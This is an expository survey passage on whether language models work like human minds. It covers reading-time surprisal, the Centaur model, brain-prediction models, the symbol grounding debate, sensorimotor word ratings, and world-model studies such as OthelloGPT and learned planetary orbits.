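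Some sentences slow readers down far more than any of these models predicts. Most people who read "The old man the boat" take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they reach the second "the". Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of several such constructions on 2,000 participants. They estimated from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then used this rate to predict the delay in the difficult ones. The predicted delays were much too short and did not show which constructions would be hardest.

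Huang's result has at least two explanations. People may do extra work that isn't prediction, such as taking apart the sentence structure they had built and building another, in which case prediction is only part of human reading. Or people may predict from only one or two structures, while a model has enough memory to keep track of many and so never gives the actual next word a very low probability. In that case, prediction by a model with a worse memory might be enough to explain human reading. Oh and Linzen recommend training models on about as much text as a person encounters, but nobody yet knows whether this would solve the problem.

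The mismatch might also depend partly on where in the model researchers measure surprisal. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that probabilities computed from a model's intermediate layers sometimes match people better than its final output. They warn that a strong fit may disappear under a different linking hypothesis, the rule that connects a model's numbers with a human measurement.

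The reading studies are evidence against the same-mechanism claim for today's large models, and they undermine the idea that models become more like people as they get better at prediction. They don't count against the text-only claim, because predicting "Tupelo" when most readers wouldn't is not a failure.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to model human behaviour in general. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments on memory, learning and decision-making, including gambling, into plain text. The transcripts included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further to predict each person's next choice, and called the result Centaur. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment better than models psychologists had designed for that task. The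 further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting brain scans. Binz's team presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

One of their main examples was a game in which the player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. There, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, with odds that slowly change. Suppose a rocket lands on the wrong planet and the player finds treasure. Someone who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, but someone who understands the game will take the other one, because it usually flies to that planet. Most people mix the two strategies. Centaur's own choices showed a similar mixture, and it could still predict people's choices when magic carpets replaced the rockets.

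Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur's success is no evidence of how people decide. To show this, they gave ordinary language models documents about the game's rewards, without training them on human choices, and compared their results with the published ones.

| System | Average loss per choice (nats) | Equivalent probability for the person's actual choice |
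|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with reward documents | 0.54 | 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without further training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current reward removed | 0.67 | 51% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The apparent reproduction of Centaur's result in the second row may have depended on information that no player had. Players learn each round's reward only after they choose, and when Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current round's reward from the documents, the ordinary models did little better than guessing (fifth row). The two groups also calculated the loss differently, and Da Pelo and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly.

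Their conceptual objection doesn't depend on that experiment. Centaur's developers trained it to match human choices, so a close match shows that the training worked, but many different procedures could produce the same choices. Centaur's procedure clearly differs from people's in some respects. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can consult the full record of the session. Binz's team had also reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how long people took over it. Llama already accounted for 75 percent before it was trained on human choices. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the link to response times follows from predicting the choices well, since people are slower when the options are closely matched.

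They make a similar point about the brain scans. They showed ordinary models one example from a real scan, then asked them to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the game. They argue that even this procedure can produce a high similarity to human recordings. The example shows which regions are usually active, so a high correlation across regions is weak evidence that a model works like a brain.

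Centaur's breadth is some evidence in its favor because, as Shah and colleagues observe, a lucky regularity in one dataset can't easily explain a good fit across many experiments. Centaur can also serve as a benchmark. A psychological theory that predicts choices much worse than Centaur is probably missing something, though the comparison doesn't show what.

### Models trained on brain recordings

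Neuroscientists are having a similar argument about foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on brain recordings. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in 2026, learned from more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*. It uses video, sound and text to predict activity at 70,000 points in the brain. In one dataset, its predictions correlated with the group's average response twice as strongly as the typical person's scan did, partly because its predictions lack the noise of a real scan.

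The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in AI models of the brain. That year, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Supporters tend to describe the models as research tools. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the IBM researcher Takuya Ito compares them to a new imaging technology, and TRIBE's developers say that its predictions still need experimental tests. Even if it doesn't work like a brain, a model that can stand in for a scanner would let researchers test thousands of stimuli cheaply and save the real scanner for the most informative ones.

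Critics object to treating prediction as explanation. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that a causal explanation requires researchers to manipulate a system's parts and see which relationships still hold. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* adds that a model of recorded activity leaves out the loop between brain, body and environment that produces behaviour. The first objection seems stronger. A network could predict every total on Marr's cash register without showing how the register adds, which researchers could learn only by opening it.

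A study of vision shows that a model can predict brain activity well and still differ from the brain. Researchers at York University in Canada compared image-recognition networks with neurons in primates, using 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears, faces and chairs. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the networks predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but the neurons' responses could not predict many of the networks' internal features. Comparisons between neurons from different animals showed no such imbalance. The usual test, which predicts neurons from networks, would miss this because a linear map can ignore any feature it doesn't need. The networks' more brain-like features were also better at predicting behaviour, so the similarity was real but partial. The result may not carry over to language models, but the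 standard brain-fit studies of language would also miss such an imbalance.

### Which claims the evidence bears on

How well a model fits brain activity is very weak evidence about the text-only and extended claims, which are about what a system can do. GPT-2 was among the models that fitted brain activity best in 2021, yet it did no better than chance on Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks. These results are consistent because GPT-2 was fitted to activity in the language network, which doesn't do the reasoning in people either. A model could also reason well with internal activity that resembled nothing in a brain.

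So far, the evidence supports only a weak version of the same-mechanism claim. Models and brains represent some of the same information about words and sentences, and both anticipate what comes next. *The neuroscience of transformers* leaves open whether transformers use a computational principle that the brain also uses, or a solution that suits digital hardware and is only loosely related to biology. To make progress on such questions, Shah and colleagues suggest comparing models that differ in one respect, such as their training objective or their memory, to find out which differences affect the match with people. In an early example of this approach, the experiments that weaken a model's short-term memory suggest that a closer match to human reading requires a model that is worse at predicting text.

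## Meaning and reference to the world

A language model's activity can predict how a brain responds to the word "coconut" even if nothing in the model is connected to actual coconuts. Cognitive scientists call the connection between a symbol and what it stands for "grounding". For a person who can pick out a coconut on a beach, the word is grounded. If a system can't ground words by learning from text, it's doubtful that text alone is enough to reproduce human intelligence, because people use language mostly to talk about things other than language.

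### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad used this example to illustrate what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

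Harnad wrote about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models face the same difficulty, although these models compute with long lists of numbers.

A learner doesn't need to ground every word separately. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that a reader can stop looking up one word after another once they know enough of the defining words, and that people almost certainly ground those first words through their senses and actions. A model trained only on text has no such starting vocabulary. Harnad's later article *Language writ large* argues that models such as ChatGPT completely lack this kind of grounding, and suggests that regularities in language at a very large scale might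 explain why their output still makes sense.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) turned the problem into an argument against language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander answers the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

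Small talk goes well. When the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send vague praise. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is. The argument behind the story is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression (sounds or marks) and something outside language, in particular what the speaker wants to communicate.
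2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away. When they tried the bear emergency on GPT-2 in December 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, newer models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out. Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail because people constantly think of new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network can also learn regularities that apply to new messages, and its training text includes far more about building things than two islanders' small talk would.

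The failed prediction doesn't refute the conclusion, because Bender and Koller define meaning by language's link to something outside it, not by the quality of a system's answers. They wrote that if a system learned to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success in text can be explained this way, critics can dispute only the argument's premises. Bender has not softened her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines".

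### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They favour conceptual role theory, which holds that a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts and that reference is one optional part of it. "Justice" refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to one, yet both are meaningful. Even for "postage stamp", they argue, the objects don't determine the meaning. We could recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one that existed only online, because we know that a stamp is something you pay for so that a letter gets delivered.

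A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that the geometry of a many-dimensional system can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one dimension. Whether text is a rich enough record of thought for a model to do this is an empirical question.

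Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations alone don't determine what a network of concepts is about, since many networks are equally coherent. Suppose a learner knew only that north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and the two lines cross at right angles. It could swap "east" and "west" throughout without contradiction, while someone who saw the sun rise could tell which was which. More text adds relations and rules out more alternatives, but some connection to the world must still determine which network is right.

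So conceptual role explains the meaning of "and" or "prime number" well, but "coconut" less well. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but they think it has some of the meaning. Much of the disagreement is about whether partial meaning counts as understanding, which may be why the field is split. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

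### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply instead to the second premise. They argue that training text is more than form because it has a history. People wrote "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Someone who learns the name from others can refer to him too, even if she never met him and her only belief about him is false. A model that learns the name from the same community might refer to him in the same way.

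*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that people borrow a name by intending to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought this intention was necessary. Whether a model can have such an intention is disputed.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a language model's words can refer, this gives little support to the text-only claim. Reference is easy to borrow because it requires so little knowledge. A model whose word "coconut" refers to coconuts might still be unable to recognise one.

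### What would make an internal state about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a fuller account. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or concept to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself |
| Sensorimotor | Sensations and movements |
| Relational | Other words |
| Communicative | What both speakers in a conversation take it to mean |
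| Epistemic | Stored facts, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them came to be about the world.

Drawing on philosophical theories of representation, they name two requirements. The first is a causal connection that carries information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire that a system can use. The second is a history of selection or learning that gives the internal state a function, so that the state can be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

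Language models can meet the first requirement indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, much as most people know about enriched uranium from what others say about it. The second requirement is harder to meet in pretraining, because a model that correctly predicts a popular myth in a text succeeds at its training task even though the myth is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training on human ratings can meet this requirement, because raters reward truthful answers and a false statement then counts as a failure. They allow that a prompt with a few worked examples may do the same for a single task.

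Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, however, so one could argue that the model's function is to convince raters. This objection is weaker when a program checks the answer, as in DeepSeek's training, or when a model runs code and reads the result, because success then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But mathematics and code are a small part of what people talk about.

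On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine recording everything millions of people see, hear and do, and training a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would be connected to sights and movements, but like a language model, it would only be continuing records of other people's encounters with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it would have much more information about the world's structure than a language model does. They don't claim that grounded states are enough for understanding.

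Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* about John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. They argue that a completely isolated room probably couldn't keep up an unrestricted conversation, because ordinary talk depends on the time and the situation. They add that a room with enough connections to the outside world to keep up such a conversation would no longer clearly lack understanding. They conclude that such stories show, at most, that isolated symbol manipulation is insufficient for understanding.

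### How little pairing is needed

Bender and Koller defended their third premise with two further cases. They argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn what a program does when it runs, and that a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture.

They conceded that real Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, but thought a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. This seems wrong for a text predictor, because working out what the program returns helps it predict the expected value in a test, even if nobody has labelled the test as one.

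Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers fitted accurate linear maps between the internal states of 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images. In another, a linear map from a vision model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions. GPT-3, given the numerical codes for a few colours, could produce good codes for other colour words. Each of these methods needs some paired examples, so Bender and Koller are right that text alone doesn't fix the connection between words and the world, but much of the structure is already in place before any pairs are provided.

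Their argument also does not count against the extended claim, because they limited it to systems trained only to predict strings. They accepted that a model could learn meaning from photographs or interaction to the extent that these show what speakers want to communicate.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

If text leaves out part of what words mean to people, the gap should be largest for features that people learn through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. They had rated the words on seven general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is; six sensory features, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling; and five features about movements of body parts. Four models answered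 the same questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images.

The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
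| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may do worst on movement because people seldom describe it, or because knowing about it depends more on having a body. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easy something is to imagine. The strength of that correlation explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. This is weak evidence that training on images caused the improvement, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways that their developers have not fully disclosed.

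A low score may also reflect a poor grasp of the rating task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words. Before this training, the model's visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it accepts images. The training raised the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58. Neither gave the model any new experience of smell or touch, so either it already had much of the relevant knowledge, or people's ratings of about 2,400 words were enough to teach it how people rate.

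Newer models do better without such help, at least when asked directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated maximum of 0.89, and larger models did better.

The result was very different when the models were asked what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mentioned these less and gave more word associations. Across all 21 models, the best correlation with the human pattern was about 0.37, whereas about 0.97 would be expected between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. This counts against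 the same-mechanism claim. It is weak evidence that the models lack knowledge, because the same models could rate such features fairly well when asked, and post-training may also affect what a model mentions unprompted.

### What blind people know about colour

People who are blind from birth can't learn about colour by touch or hearing, so what they know about it must come from language and reasoning about what they are told. In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth to sort animals by appearance. The blind adults largely agreed with sighted people about shape and skin texture, but not about colour, although colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. They seemed to rely more on inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was than on remembering descriptions.

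In a 2021 study, the same laboratory found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably share a colour and that two cars may not, and they gave similar reasons. The blind adults had learned more from language about why things have the colours they do than about the colours of particular things.

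This is good evidence that a mind can understand a property it has never perceived. It doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind people hear, touch and move, and so have the grounded starting vocabulary that Harnad thought a dictionary reader needs. Language models also have almost the opposite profile, since they have read many times that bananas are yellow.

### One child's camera

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) asked how much experience it takes to connect first words with things. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of one child's waking life, from a camera he wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had one part for images and one for transcribed speech. Training made the two parts' outputs more similar when an image and an utterance occurred together, and less similar otherwise.

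The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 62 percent of the time across 22 words, where guessing would give 25 percent. With unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a white background, it scored about 35 percent across 64 words.

Bender and Koller had argued that children need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. They cite experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from someone looking at the object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. Vong's network did not track what anyone was attending to. It may still have benefited from joint attention, because the camera pointed roughly where the child was facing, and parents often name what their child is looking at. The network also received written words instead of sound, and the tests covered mostly nouns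 for visible things.

The network learned by matching pictures with speech, not by predicting the next token, so the experiment supports the extended claim but isn't evidence for or against the text-only claim. For words like "ball", a fairly small amount of video can supply the link between word and object that the octopus lacked. Nobody has shown the same for "heavy" or "itchy", which describe qualities a camera can't record.

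## Internal models of how the world works

A system that connects the word "ball" with balls may still be unable to work out what happens when one rolls off a table. To do that, it needs a world model, an internal representation of a situation that lets it infer what would follow from events or actions, including new ones. If the text-only claim is true, learning to predict text must produce such models.

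### A definition that researchers can test

A world model is more than a store of facts or a set of local rules that predict well. A system may contain the sentence "dropped glasses break" and still not work out what happens to the glasses on a tray that someone tips. A visitor who has memorised rules such as "left at the bakery, right at the church" will reach her hotel if she follows them, but one wrong turn leaves her lost, whereas someone with a map can find another way.

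Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this difference into a test. It applies to worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street networks. A model has recovered such a world if, for every state $q$ and every sequence of moves $s$ that leads to it,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

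Here $L^W(q)$ is the set of continuations that the rules allow from that state, and $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations to which the model gives more than a negligible probability. So if two routes end at the same corner, the model must allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, the model must allow at least one onward journey after one route but not after the other.

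This definition is only about outputs. Other researchers look inside a network for the representation itself, and the two methods don't always agree.

### What infants expect of objects

People seem to have some kind of world model before they learn words. Psychologists can't question a baby, so they measure how long it looks at an event. They repeat an event until the baby loses interest, then show it new ones. If the baby looks longer at one of these, it has probably noticed something new or unexpected.

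In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind it. The rising screen hid the box and either stopped where the box should be or swung through the space it occupied. The babies looked longer at the impossible full swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times. When the box stood out of the screen's path, they showed no such preference.

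In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds perceive cause and effect. Some babies watched a film in which one brick hit another, which moved off at once. Others watched a version in which the second brick moved after a delay. When the researchers played the films backwards, the first group regained more interest. Both reversals changed the direction of movement, but only reversing the first film also swapped which brick caused the other to move.

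Spelke attributes such results to core knowledge, a small set of innate systems for objects, agents, numbers and places. The object system represents objects as holding together, moving along continuous paths and affecting each other only on contact. Critics reply that babies sometimes look longer at what is familiar, and that five months of watching objects may be enough to learn how they behave. On either view, infants don't get these expectations from language. This counts against the same-mechanism claim but doesn't rule out a machine learning the same expectations from text.

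### A network that learned Othello

Games allow a cleaner test of what a sequence predictor learns, because researchers know the true state of the game after every move. In Othello, players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

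Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor the board, only each game's moves as a list of squares, with one token per square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. Recalling earlier games can't explain this, a point *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes about similar results.

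Li and colleagues then tried to recover the state of the board from the network's internal activity. They trained probes, small classifiers that use this activity to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. So the researchers also altered the board inside the network. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the internal activity $x$ in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there:

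$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board that the probe reads, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between them and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise still contain traces of the original board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is the stronger evidence, because it shows that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

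The first probes had to be fairly complex, so they might have been computing part of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this concern. It showed that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When the squares were labelled this way, a simple linear probe was more than 99 percent accurate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

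The network also contains many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer closely follow short rules about a few squares, for example that a move is legal because of a particular diagonal. Such rules are compatible with a world model, since a person looking at a board also has to check the lines one by one. But local rules also help update the network's internal record of the board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found in earlier work, that marks three squares in a row as the opponent's when the opponent has just played next to them and the nearest two are occupied. The rule doesn't take into account whose discs those are, so on its own it would sometimes be wrong. The network apparently keeps its record accurate by combining many imperfect rules.

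### Valid directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied their definition to journeys through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned them into sequences of directions such as "north, east", then trained three transformers to predict the next direction. One learned from the shortest routes, one from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random routes.

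All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every direction they predicted was possible at the current intersection, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new journeys. But when two different routes led to the same place, the networks often allowed different continuations from there. The table also shows how the networks performed when the researchers replaced some of their turns with other valid ones, as if the driver had met a detour.

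| Training routes | Same place treated alike (1 = always) | Valid journeys, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route network's directions, interpreting them as charitably as they could. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

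However, the network that produced this impossible map was also the one that handled detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a system fragile. The network trained on shortest routes may have failed partly because its training data contained no examples of a driver leaving the best route and recovering.

The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games usually predicted legal moves, but it failed Vafa's tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. The network trained on 20 million random games passed the tests and kept playing legally after forced moves. The random games were both more varied and more numerous, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

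### Why good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the world, by their definition, if its next-token predictions are exactly right, meaning that it never allows an invalid token or excludes a valid one. But a model can be almost exactly right without tracking the state of the world at all. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven ignores the state of the board. Yet in more than 99 percent of positions every move it allows is legal, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

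Two situations can allow the same next token and lead to different tokens only much later. Telling them apart does little to improve next-token accuracy, or to reduce the training loss if the difference affects few tokens, as with the culprit's name in a detective novel.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found signs of this shortcut in Othello. They trained networks further on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. The networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves, but they still retained information about the rest of the board. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could identify which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one without that earlier training.

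### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues studied whether a transformer makes the same step from predicting orbits to explaining them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

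They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For one set of solar systems it found $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance, and it found a different formula for each further set. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law from the same data.

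The researchers gave the network two true force values for each test orbit, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so might be impossible to infer from the positions. Only the distance varied within an orbit, but the network still failed.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it represented space only imprecisely, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training input so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

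What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two:

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \Delta t^2 \, \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}(t)}{\lVert \mathbf{r}(t) \rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's present motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. With a context of two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the network's activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With a context of 100 positions, the probe read the force less accurately ($R^2$ of about 0.9) but could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, so the network had learned a Keplerian model, which describes the orbit as an ellipse.

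Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics if their design encourages it. But they chose a context length of two because they already knew the law, and all their planets orbited a star of the same mass, which made the force easier to find. Their networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately than those with short ones. So with a long context, the training objective may favour the less general model.

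Newton's law appears many times in the training data of language models, but they can still fail to apply it. In a small test from 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. The researchers told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to recognise which law applied.

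### Towers of blocks and canoe races

Most people can see at a glance whether a tower of blocks will fall. In a study published in January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed pictures of block towers to language models that accept images, and also tested the models on causal reasoning and judgments about other people. The models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the tower was stable. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about those of 2026.

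In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) takes the study as support for a different approach. He and his colleagues had already built a program that reconstructs such a scene in three dimensions and, like a video game, simulates the next few moments. It runs the simulation many times with slight variations. The program's judgments closely matched people's, and without further training it could also predict whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. Tenenbaum thinks brains are built to make such models from the start, and that language later helps people build new ones.

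He therefore uses a language model as a translator. It turns sentences into a probabilistic program, a piece of code that describes what might be true and how likely it is, and a separate procedure does the reasoning. One of his examples is about canoe races. In a simplified version, the system reads that Sam beat Val and has to judge how strong Sam is. The language model turns the result into a condition in the code and the question into a query. It also proposes some background assumptions, such as that athletes are weak, average or strong with equal probability, that the stronger one wins, and that ties are decided by chance. A weak Sam would then beat an unknown opponent with probability 1/6, an average Sam with 1/2 and a strong Sam with 5/6. By Bayes' rule,

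$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{5/6}{1/6 + 1/2 + 5/6} = \frac{5}{9}$$

The probability that Sam is strong rises from 33 to about 56 percent. If the system is then told that Val had a stomach virus, the language model can add a rule to the program that illness lowers an athlete's strength by one level. The three chances of winning become 1/2, 5/6 and 1, and the probability that Sam is strong falls to 3/7, or about 43 percent, because beating a sick opponent is weaker evidence of strength.

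In the real experiments, participants made up complications of this kind, including the virus. A prototype matched other people's judgments more closely than a language model reasoning in words did. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. In most of the areas where such programs predict people well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code, and nobody knows how a mind would acquire such code. The experiments also measure how closely answers match people's judgments, not whether the answers are correct.

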